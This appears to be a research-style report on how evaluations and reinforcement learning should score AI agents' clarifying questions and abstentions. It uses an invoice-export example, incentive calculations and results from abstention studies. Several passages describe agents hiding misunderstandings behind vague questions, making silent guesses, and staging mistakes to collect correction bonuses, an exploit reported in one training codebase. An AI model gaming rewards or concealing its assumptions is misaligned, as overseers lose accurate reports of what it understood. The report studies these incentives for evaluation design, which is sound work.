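# How evaluations should score questions that expose a model's mistaken assumption

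## What a revealing question is and the four ways to score it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, in which it reads files, runs programs, makes changes and sometimes consults the user who set the task. Developers test agents with evaluations, which pair a task with a method of grading what the agent does. A clarifying question is one the agent asks the user to learn something it needs for the task. Such a question is hard to grade when its wording shows that the agent has misunderstood the task. The question is useful because it lets the user correct the error, but it is also evidence of the error.

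Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a discount field to the invoice export. The project has two exporters, one for PDF and one for CSV. According to the README, the PDF exporter is retired. The agent asks, "Should the discount go above or below the total on the PDF?" The user replies, "I meant the CSV," and the agent then edits the CSV exporter.

The agent's belief that the discount belongs on the PDF is a mistaken assumption. A mistaken assumption is a false belief that the agent relies on, whether about the task, the user's intent or the working environment. A revealing question is a clarifying question whose wording shows that the agent holds a mistaken assumption. Agents ask clarifying questions in ordinary use. For example, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a mode in which Google's coding agent reads a project without changing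 it and questions the user before proposing a plan.

### How a question gives a mistake away

Sociologists who study conversation have long known this pattern. In *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff (1992) describes a press officer at a civil defence headquarters who asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The officer means roads, and the misunderstanding becomes clear only when the engineer starts pointing out shelters. Schegloff calls the officer's correction third position repair because it comes third, after the request and a reply that shows how the listener understood it. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) applies the idea to AI models that act on a misread instruction and must then interpret the user's correction. In the invoice exchange, the second step is a question, so the correction comes before the agent has changed any file.

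When the agent asks "Above or below the total on the PDF?", it correctly assumes that a PDF export exists. Its mistake is in the choice it offers, which assumes that the discount belongs on the PDF. By the logicians Belnap and Steel's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* sets out, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. The agent's question therefore presupposes that the discount belongs on the PDF. A reply that denies the presupposition, such as "I meant the CSV", is called a corrective answer.

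A revealing question does not guarantee that the user will correct the agent. Listeners routinely adjust to what a speaker takes for granted, which linguists call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) observes that this works when the information is uncontentious and unremarkable. People who hear about "Fred's sister" seldom object that they didn't know Fred had one. A busy user may likewise read "above or below the total" and type "below", and the agent then edits a retired exporter with what looks like approval. How likely the user is to correct the agent depends on the user's attention and on how plainly the wording shows the assumption.

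The agent's assumption is much harder to miss in "I assume you mean the PDF exporter, is that right?" Schegloff separates understanding that speakers display while doing something else from utterances designed to check understanding. The question about the total displays the agent's belief in the first way, and the question that begins "I assume" is a check. It also resembles what Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, call a restricted offer, the most specific of three ways listeners signal trouble. The listener proposes an interpretation ("she had a boy?") and the other person need only confirm or reject it.

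The least specific way in their scheme is the open request, such as "Huh?", which leaves the other person to work out what went wrong. "Can you tell me more about the export?" comes close to that. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents clarify ambiguous instructions, counts such generic questions as a type of failure because they don't specify which details are missing. The agent may hold the same belief about the PDF, but neither the user nor a grader can see it, so the question is not a revealing one. If the user answers that the accounts department imports the file every month, that would help an agent that is weighing both exporters but might not help one that has already settled on the PDF.

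An agent may also make a silent guess, which means acting on an uncertain assumption without telling or asking the user, as when it edits the PDF exporter and reports that the job is done. *ClarEval* gives the example of an agent that always takes "clean up" to mean deleting records with missing values. Andrej Karpathy has similarly complained that coding agents make wrong assumptions and keep building on them without checking (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*). An agent that announces "I will assume you mean the PDF exporter" and carries on at once is a borderline case, because it tells the user its guess but leaves them little time to object.

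### Avoidable mistakes, unavoidable ones and the user's own

The agent in the example could have avoided its mistake, because one line of the README would have ruled out the PDF. An avoidable mistake is a mistaken assumption that information already available to the agent would have corrected. The definition covers both an agent that never opened the README and one that read it but lost track of the line. The transcript (the full record of the agent's messages, actions and exchanges with the user) will often show which happened.

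Suppose the README didn't contain that line. Both exporters are in use, the request mentions only "the invoice export", and the files don't show which one the user means. The agent asks the same question, word for word, and gets the same correction. Its assumption is still false, but more reading wouldn't have corrected it. A critic can still say the agent should have asked which exporter the user meant instead of assuming one, but that fault is overconfidence rather than careless reading.

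OpenAI's planning instructions for its coding agent, Codex, make much the same distinction. *Plan prompt (#9877)*, one version of those instructions, requires the agent to search the project for discoverable facts before asking the user. The agent should ask about preferences and trade-offs early, since it often cannot discover them and should not silently assume them. The invoice case concerns a discoverable fact if it includes the line about the retired exporter, and the user's intent if it does not.

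In real projects, it can be hard to tell whether a mistake was avoidable. A README at the top of the project is easy to find but can be out of date, and a remark attached to a code change two years ago is hard to find. Whoever calls a mistake avoidable is also judging how much an agent should read before it asks.

Sometimes the false belief belongs to the user. Suppose the user had written, "Add the discount to the PDF invoices we send out," unaware that colleagues had retired them, and the agent had replied, "The README lists the PDF exporter as retired. Do you want this in the CSV?" *CLEAT* (2026), which concerns training agents to clarify, describes a user who asks which of two phrases puts its adjectives in the right order and wrongly states that the order follows word length. An agent that accepts this rule picks the wrong phrase, so it should question the rule. A grader who deducted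 points whenever a question revealed a false belief would penalize the agent for catching the user's error, so any scoring rule for revealing questions must first establish whose belief was false.

### How graders see the exchange

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes three kinds of grader. Code-based graders run automatic checks, often on the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. For the invoice task, a test could export a sample invoice as CSV and look for the discount. Such checks are fast, cheap and reproducible. Judge models are language models that grade another model's output, usually against a set of written criteria called a rubric. They can grade conversation and other free-form output, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and evaluators have to calibrate them against people. Human graders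 set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

A program can count an agent's questions, but it takes a judge model or a person to recognize that "above or below the total on the PDF" reveals a mistake. The grader must know that the user wants the CSV and notice that the question assumes the PDF. Automated evaluations also often use a language model to simulate the user and answer the agent's questions. Whether this simulated user replies "I meant the CSV" or just "below" depends partly on the evaluator's instructions, so the same question from the same agent can lead to finished work that passes or fails.

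### Four positions

One position is to credit the question, because it took the user only a few words to answer and prevented an edit to code that nobody uses. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists misunderstanding the task among the risks of agents that act on a user's behalf. Its example is an assistant that hears "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files, and one of its remedies is to ask clarifying questions when an action is sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent. An agent that asks will sometimes expose a misunderstanding, and advocates of credit regard that as the remedy working. But if only questions earn points, an agent that reads the README, edits the CSV exporter and has nothing to ask will score lower than the agent that asked, even though it is the better reader.

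Those who would penalize the misunderstanding compare the agent with that better reader. The user had to supply a fact that was already in the project. *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, another version of the Codex instructions, contains the rule "Never ask questions you can answer from your environment." The user also caught the mistake only by luck, because the agent's question about placement happened to include the word "PDF". If the agent had asked, "Above or below the total?", the user would probably have missed the error. Some existing scoring already allows for a similar penalty. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) deducts 4 of 10 points when a model's clarifying questions miss the most critical unknown. The case for a penalty is strongest when the agent could have avoided the mistake, and much weaker when the README doesn't contain the answer. According to Anthropic's guide, agents should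 not fail because a task was ambiguous, and an agent that guesses wrong between two live exporters faced an ambiguous task. A penalty also has to apply to silent guesses, or it will affect only the agents whose questions were worded openly enough to show the error.

If a useful question earns one point and a misunderstanding loses one, the agent in the example scores zero, the same as an agent that understood the task and asked nothing. Recording "misread which exporter" and "asked in time for the user to correct it" as separate entries distinguishes the two agents. Anthropic gives similar general advice for judge models, which is to use a separate judge for each dimension of a task. *SWE-Clar* (2026) goes further and uses separate runs to test an agent's understanding of the requirements and its ability to implement them, because a test question might reveal a requirement. However, anyone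 who must pick one agent, or give a model one reward, still has to decide how much each entry counts.

The last position is to score only the finished work. The user wanted a discount in the CSV file and got one. Anthropic's engineers found that checking the exact steps of a run was too rigid, since agents regularly reach good results in ways the designers had not foreseen. They advise that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. On this view, a good question needs no points of its own because its benefit shows up in the work, and nobody has to decide what a sentence presupposed. But this outcome score does not distinguish an agent that read the README from one whose mistake the user corrected. The engineers also suggest grading the transcript when the way an agent deals with the user matters.

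The positions come apart on four versions of the invoice task:

| What the agent does | Credit the question | Charge for the misunderstanding | Record both | Finished work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the README, edits the CSV exporter, asks nothing | No credit | No charge | Understood; no question | Pass |
| Asks about the total on the PDF; the user corrects it | Credit | Charge | Misunderstood; useful question | Pass |
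| Asks to hear more about the export; the user mentions the CSV | Perhaps some credit | Nothing visible to charge | Understanding unknown; vague question | Pass |
| Edits the PDF exporter without asking | No credit | Charge, if the grader looks for it | Misunderstood; no question | Fail |

### What the grade is for

Some of the disagreement may come from people wanting to use the grade for different purposes. *Improving assessment systems by clarifying testing purposes* (Ho, 2022) argues that no single school test can serve all purposes well. It distinguishes tests used to help teachers teach, select students, monitor a school system, and decide rewards and sanctions, and warns against using scores from one for another. Grades for agents have at least three uses: measuring how well an agent understands its tasks, choosing between models, and training them.

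A revealing question is useful for measurement because it exposes a mistaken belief that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The evaluator wants to record the misunderstanding and whether it was avoidable, but has little reason to add either to a total score. Counting only revealing questions would be misleading, because an agent that asks vague questions or guesses without asking would seem to understand more than it does.

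A company choosing between two coding agents wants correct exports and little time spent on supervision. Outcome scores cover much of this. If two agents do the work equally well, the one that reads the README instead of interrupting the user is the better choice, so some penalty for avoidable interruptions makes sense. The size of the penalty depends on how much a minute of the user's time matters compared with a wrong file.

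Training is the hardest case because reinforcement learning adjusts a model's behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward, so the score changes the behaviour it measures. A penalty for visible misunderstandings might teach a model to read the README first, or it might teach it to hide the misunderstanding by asking about "the export" without mentioning the PDF. Ho points out that under high-stakes pressure even well-designed tests yield inflated scores over time. The three uses are also hard to keep separate in practice. Anthropic's guide lists giving researchers metrics to optimise against as a benefit of evaluations, so a penalty introduced only to measure understanding can later become a training target.

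## What a simple model of incentives implies

A penalty can make an agent read more carefully or hide its misunderstandings, depending partly on the score each option earns. Researchers have calculated these scores for abstention (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"). Their result explains why many evaluations favour guessing, and a small extension of it covers questions.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

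Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model never maximizes its expected score by abstaining when responses are graded only as right or wrong. Their grader gives every response either 1 or 0, and every abstention 0. The model doesn't know which responses earn a 1, and the result holds whatever it believes about them. Because the list of possible responses is finite and at least one must earn a 1, the model must give at least one response a nonzero chance of earning it. That response has an expected score above zero, which is more than an abstention earns. Asked for a stranger's birthday, a model that picks a date at random scores on average about 1/365 of a point more than a model that admits it doesn't know.

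The same team checked ten evaluations used on four influential leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems, which scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty patch. The exception is WildBench, in which judge models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. But "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 there for being unhelpful, while a fair reply that contains factual errors gets 5 or 6.

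Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for requesting clarification. If nobody can answer, asking a question ends the attempt and scores zero, just as abstaining does. If a user can reply, the agent goes on to finish the task, and the proof no longer applies. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges this limit with the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Such misreadings do not fit the paper's definition of an error, which depends only on the prompt and the response.

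### Penalties for errors and credit for abstaining

The classic remedy for guessing is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L. A model that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)L on average by answering, which is higher than the score for abstaining only when p exceeds L/(1 + L).

The grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving wrong answers 0 and abstentions a credit of t = L/(1 + L). Adding L to each of the three original scores and dividing by 1 + L converts the first scheme into the second. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a credit of 0.5, a penalty of 3 to 0.75 and a penalty of 9 to 0.9. Any three scores for right, wrong and abstaining reduce to a single threshold, as long as abstaining scores at least as much as a wrong answer and less than a right one. In *The Missing "I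 Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) traces the threshold t to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input. Ravikumar considers interactive settings, where an agent commits itself over several turns, an open problem.

### When asking pays

This small model is original to this report. Correct work still scores 1 and wrong work −L. The agent relies on an assumption that is right with probability p. It can make a silent guess or ask a candid question, one whose wording shows what the agent assumes. Any question lowers the score by c to account for the user's time. If the assumption is false, the candid question is a revealing question. The user then corrects the error, the work comes out right, and the grader subtracts m for the misunderstanding.

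A silent guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. A candid question earns 1 − c − (1 − p)m. Asking therefore wins when

(1 − p)(1 + L − m) > c.

The left side is the chance that the assumption is false, multiplied by the agent's net gain from the correction. The correction turns −L into 1, but the agent loses m in getting it.

Suppose p is 0.7, L is 0 and c is 0.05. A silent guess earns 0.70 and a candid question with no charge earns 0.95. Asking earns more until m reaches about 0.83, so only a heavy charge makes this agent prefer a silent guess. The threshold is lower for more confident agents. It falls to 0.5 at p = 0.9, and at p = 0.95 the agent is indifferent even with no charge, so any charge makes it prefer to guess.

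With m set to zero, this is a standard value-of-information calculation, which compares how much information is expected to improve a decision with the burden of getting it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate that improvement and ask a question only if the improvement exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. On tasks that included diagnosing illnesses and choosing flights, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that chooses between asking and acting on the same principle. Dong and colleagues deduct nothing for what a question shows about the agent that asks it, so the charge m is new here.

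### How a charge makes questions vague

The agent has a third option, which is to ask something like "Can you tell me more about the export?" and keep its assumption to itself. Suppose this vague question also costs c, attracts no charge, and repairs a false assumption with probability q. It earns 1 − c − (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 + L) on average. A candid question beats it only when

m < (1 − q)(1 + L).

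This condition does not depend on p or c. If q is 0.8 and L is 0, the limit is 0.2, about a quarter of the deduction that would make a silent guess score higher than a candid question. The table shows the average score for each option when p is 0.7 and c is 0.05.

| Charge m | Silent guess | Vague question | Candid question | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 | Candid |
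| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.92 | Candid |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Candid and vague tie |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Vague |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.68 | Vague |

A penalty too small to stop the agent from asking questions can still make it hide its assumption. With these numbers, no penalty would stop it from asking, because a vague question earns 0.89 however large m is. Switching to vague questions hurts the user, because candid questions correct every false assumption while vague ones miss a fifth of them, so 6% of tasks now end in wrong work. The evaluator also now sees fewer misunderstandings and may conclude that the agent understands its tasks better.

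Current models tend to be vague even without an incentive. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models relying on prompting alone either asked for clarification on every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information.

An evaluator might also apply the penalty m to silent guesses whenever a mistaken assumption leads to wrong work. This removes the advantage of silence, because the agent now loses m for a false assumption whether it asks or guesses. It does much less to discourage vagueness, because a vague question that succeeds still leaves no wrong work or visible mistake for the grader to penalize. The limit on m rises from (1 − q)(1 + L) to (1 − q)(1 + L)/q, which in the example is only from 0.2 to 0.25.

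Raising L, the penalty for wrong work, is more effective because an agent that asks vaguely still risks the penalty. The limit on m is 0.4 when L is 1 and 0.8 when L is 3. Deducting 0.05 for every vague question also helps, raising the limit to about 0.37 when L is 0. But the grader then has to recognize vagueness reliably, and an agent with no particular assumption may have good reason to ask an open question.

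### What a charge can achieve

The main reason to penalize misunderstandings is to make the agent check before it asks. Suppose that reading the README would settle the matter and would take time and computing worth k. An agent that reads first earns 1 − k, and it prefers reading to asking a candid question when k is less than c + (1 − p)m. Without a penalty, the agent in the example reads first only if k is less than 0.05. A penalty of 0.2 raises that threshold to 0.11.

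Raising the penalty above 0.2 doesn't make the agent read more, because it can ask a vague question instead. If the README doesn't contain the answer, even a small penalty prompts no useful reading and only gives the agent less reason to ask a question that reveals its mistaken assumption.

A similar limit applies in the economics of law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model people who have committed a harmful act and can report themselves in return for a reduced sanction. Those who don't report pay the full sanction only if the authority examines them. People therefore report themselves only if the reduced sanction is no larger than the full sanction multiplied by the chance of an examination. If the full fine is 1,000 dollars and the authority examines one person in ten, the reduced fine can be at most 100 dollars.

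If the authority asks people who confess for exactly 100 dollars, the discount does not weaken deterrence, because offenders already expected to lose 100 dollars on average. The authority also saves the cost of examining them. If it asks for 200 dollars instead, offenders keep quiet and still expect to lose 100, so the higher amount adds no deterrence. Similarly, the agent will reveal a false assumption only if the penalty for doing so is no more than its expected loss from hiding it, (1 − q)(1 + L).

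Self-reporting in Kaplow and Shavell's model mainly saves enforcement costs. They mention only in a footnote that it can also reduce harm, as when early news of a toxic spill allows a quicker clean-up. This benefit is central when an agent asks a question, because the user can correct the error before it does harm. So the agent in the example would still ask a candid question at a charge of 0.8 rather than guess silently, even if the grader never charged silent guesses for the misunderstanding itself.

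### How a bonus pays for staged mistakes

If charges encourage concealment, the evaluator could add a bonus, b, to the score for each mistake that a question reveals. Consider an agent that has read the README and knows the user means the CSV exporter. It earns 1 by doing the work. If it pretends to assume the PDF exporter and lets the user correct it, it earns 1 − c + b. Staging the mistake earns more whenever b exceeds c, which is 0.05 in the example, unless the grader can tell a staged mistake from a real one. Innocent people in Kaplow and Shavell's model have no such incentive, because confessing brings them a sanction and no reward.

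A bonus below c avoids this problem but has very little effect. Without a bonus, the agent in the example stops asking once it is 95% sure of its assumption. A bonus of 0.05 raises that threshold to about 95.2%, whereas setting L to 1 raises it to 97.5%. Even this small bonus discourages reading. At p = 0.7, the agent reads the README only if reading costs less than 0.035, compared with 0.05 without the bonus.

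Staged mistakes have already occurred in training. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer and then give a final one. Part of the reward is for correcting a flawed first answer, which creates an incentive to make the first answer worse. They report that this exploit has occurred in their own codebase. They therefore still reward a correct first answer at full weight and check that first-answer accuracy does not fall.

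The incentive does not always produce the behaviour. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method whose second stage gives one point for each of two attempts that is correct, plus a bonus equal to the improvement from the first attempt to the second multiplied by a constant, ideally above 1. With such a constant, a wrong attempt followed by a correct one earns more (1 plus the constant) than two correct attempts (2 points). Yet first-attempt accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. The first stage of training had kept the model's first attempts close to those of the original model, which may have helped.

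### Which assumptions matter

Whether an agent asks depends above all on whether it suspects that it may be wrong, because it decides using its own estimate of p. If it is 99% sure, it expects to gain only 0.01 from asking when L is 0, which is less than the 0.05 it loses by asking. It therefore won't ask, even if assumptions of this kind turn out false 30% of the time. L would have to exceed 4 before it asked, and a completely certain agent would not ask however large the penalty. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), which studies agents that weigh whether information is worth gathering, likewise finds that good decisions depend on calibrated prior beliefs, meaning beliefs that match how often things turn out to be true.

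Many questions that reveal a mistaken assumption come from agents that don't suspect they have made one. The agent in the invoice example may have no doubts about the PDF, so it has no reason to consider a penalty for revealing its mistake.

The agent must also know the scoring rule, since it cannot respond to a penalty it doesn't know about. Kalai and colleagues recommend open rubrics, which state the scoring in the prompt, and the models in their experiment abstained more often when the stated credit for abstaining was higher. Kaplow and Shavell expect people to have similar gaps in knowledge. Some offenders underestimate the sanction or the chance of facing it. Others don't realize they have done anything wrong. For example, a firm may not know that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance.

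Reinforcement learning may have the same effects on a model that never doubted the PDF and never saw the rule, since it could still reinforce vague wording. In that case, p is better read as the share of similar tasks in which the assumption is right than as the model's confidence.

In this model, a candid question always repairs the error, but real users may overlook the mistaken assumption it reveals and just type "below". If a candid question succeeds with probability a, the limit on m falls to (a − q)(1 + L), which is 0.1 when a is 0.9, q is 0.8 and L is 0. If a is below q, the vague question is better even with no penalty. The user's answer may also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns agents that adapt to a user's preferences, includes this risk. Its "ask" action has a fixed penalty and sometimes returns a false answer.

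Grading errors also lower the limit. If the grader wrongly penalizes one in ten candid questions whose assumption was correct, the limit in the main example falls from 0.2 to about 0.16. These limits depend on how often each kind of question repairs an error, and the 0.8 used for q is only an illustration. An evaluator would have to measure those rates with real users before choosing a penalty.

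## Whether models respond to a stated scoring rule

The calculations so far assume that a model acts on its expected score. Researchers have tested this for abstention by stating the scoring rule in the prompt and checking whether models decline more questions as the penalty for errors increases.

### Four frontier models and a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They ran the questions first with no scoring rule, then with a rule that set the penalty for an error at 0, 1, 3 or 9. For a penalty of 3, the added line reads "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and gives an abstention 75% of full credit. The scores below use the equivalent scale on which an abstention earns 0.

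The team also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first, and if they don't, it abstains. When the stated penalty is 0, the rule forbids abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead. Each cell of the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | No rule, accuracy | Stated penalty of 0 | Stated penalty of 1 |
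|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

When the prompt states no rule and answers are scored by accuracy, the check looks harmful because it withholds some correct answers. When the rule is stated, the check raises all four models' scores at every penalty. A developer who judges by accuracy would therefore reject a method that reduces errors and that the stated rule would favor. But this comparison is weak evidence of whether the models themselves act on the rule, because the check also helps when the prompt doesn't mention a penalty. If answers given with no stated rule are scored with one point deducted per error, the check raises Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

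Comparing scores shows how the models themselves respond to a stated rule, without the check. For answers given with no stated rule, subtracting the score at a penalty of 1 from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers (0.28 for Gemini 3 Pro). That share gives a rough estimate of what the same answers would have earned at higher penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives the scores the models earned when the prompt stated those penalties. Each cell in the next table gives the score with the rule unstated, then with it stated.

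| Model | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43, 0.46 | −0.13, −0.05 | −1.8, −1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05, 0.18 | −0.83, −0.31 | −3.5, −1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02, 0.22 | −0.92, −0.17 | −3.7, −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07, 0.14 | −0.53, −0.20 | −2.3, −1.0 |

All four models adjusted to the stated scoring rule, some of them a good deal, but they still abstained too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below 0, the score it could have earned by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were correct, although under the rule it should have answered only when it was at least 90% confident.

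Models can respond much more strongly to a plain instruction. With no rule, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and o4-mini only 2.6%. The older o4-mini had higher accuracy, 20.6% against GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, even though it answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly. With an instruction never to abstain, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and had higher accuracy, 21.8% against o4-mini's 20.2%.

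### Penalties without a threshold

Kalai and colleagues' rule states how confident the model must be to answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) left the model to work out that threshold from the scoring. Their prompts gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", deducted 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked the model to maximize its expected reward. A control prompt also allowed "I don't know" but didn't mention points. The 11 models tested included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all now well behind the frontier.

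On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, though the models got between 6% and 36% wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate loses about 5 points per question on average. Abstention also stayed near zero on school mathematics. Answering nearly every problem is defensible there at the lower penalties, since most models got 85% to 96% right and a penalty of 5 requires only 83% confidence to answer. At a penalty of 100 the required confidence rises to 99%, so answering nearly every problem is a clear mistake.

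Graduate-level science questions were an exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that harder questions make it easier for a model to detect its own uncertainty. Still, on one ambiguous salary problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 gave a wrong figure even after reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply.

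The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more strongly to the stated scoring rule. They were newer, were told the threshold explicitly, and faced different questions, so the two experiments can't show which difference mattered.

### The option to abstain matters more than its price

Moon asked whether a rise in abstention shows that a model is following the threshold. The main test used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule on four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), each saved at three stages of training, for 12 versions in total. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'," abstention rose to 91%.

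With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain even more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same threshold change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. When Moon removed the scoring rule and kept only the added line, abstention still rose from 4% to 54%.

Models that already abstain on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold have little room to abstain more, so Moon also reports results for four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line present. The higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points. Wording had a much larger effect. At the same 75% threshold, a version in penalty points produced 24% abstention and two paraphrases produced 35% and 10%. Asking models to say "I don't know" when unsure of the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%.

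Moon also looked for inconsistent decisions. A model that applies the threshold consistently, and whose confidence in an answer stays fixed, would not decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. Such reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for one model. Random variation may explain some of them, and the stated threshold may itself change a model's confidence.

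Not knowing how likely they are to be right cannot fully explain why the models respond so little to the stated threshold. Moon tested this by giving them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt described the choice abstractly, with no actual question. Qwen3-14B, one of the additional models, reached 0.46 on the version with real questions, yet its abstention on its own answers rose by only 3.4 points between the two thresholds.

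Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions from which they had removed the correct option. The prompt said that a correct answer earned 4 points, abstaining earned 0, and an error lost 0.5, 1 or 2. Increasing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 raises the confidence above which guessing improves the expected score from 11% to 33%, but telling the model to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

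Moon's models are much smaller than the frontier models, which did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. The results are still a reason for caution, because models that abstain much more after evaluators announce a penalty may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the penalty itself.

### What training changes

A scoring rule stated in the prompt works only if the model applies it while answering, by estimating its chance of being right and comparing that with the rule's threshold. The model's weights stay the same, and the next prompt can state a different rule. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the weights. It makes higher-scoring sampled responses more likely, so the model learns a habit suited to the penalty used in training.

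Mohamadi and colleagues trained models in this way and call the method Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer receives a fixed penalty. They trained a separate model for each penalty. The table shows how Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, performed on 2,538 hard competition mathematics problems after this training.

| Penalty in training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
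|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered accuracy by less than a point. A penalty of 10 removed three quarters of the errors but lowered accuracy by 26 points. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned something about where it was likely to fail. When trained with a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

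The team then tried to get the same range of behaviour from one model by varying the penalty between 0 and 10 during training and stating it in each prompt. The model abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty, but its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model can ignore the stated penalty and still earn a decent reward by treating every penalty as the average, 3.6. Training a model on a constant penalty of 3.6 worked slightly better than varying it.

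Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, separate the two effects more directly. Before training, Qwen3-14B barely followed a stated threshold, answering 78% of 200 trivia questions at a threshold of 60% and 75% at a threshold of 95%. The team then ran 12 rounds of reinforcement learning, three for each of four variants. On the main trivia test, the share of questions answered fell from 79% to between 28% and 46%, depending on the variant, and the error rate among those answers fell from 43% to between 22% and 31%.

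Training clearly made the model more cautious, but hardly more responsive to the rule. One variant was rewarded according to the threshold stated in each prompt, while another saw the same variation in stated thresholds but was always rewarded using 75%. When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions answered fell by 2.0 points in the first variant and 2.2 points in the second. The first variant scored better on average, but which variant did better changed between training runs, so the comparison is inconclusive.

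Part of the difficulty may be that the algorithm learns by comparing each sampled response with the others to the same question. Under Terven and colleagues' scoring, a higher threshold lowers the score of every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount. If all the samples are answers, the deduction cancels out, so the threshold affects learning only when some samples are abstentions.

Habits learned in training can also depend on wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. At 75% it answered 1%. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that 1% to more than 92%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the answer rate fall as the threshold rose, as it should, but the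 added sentence still undid the model's caution.

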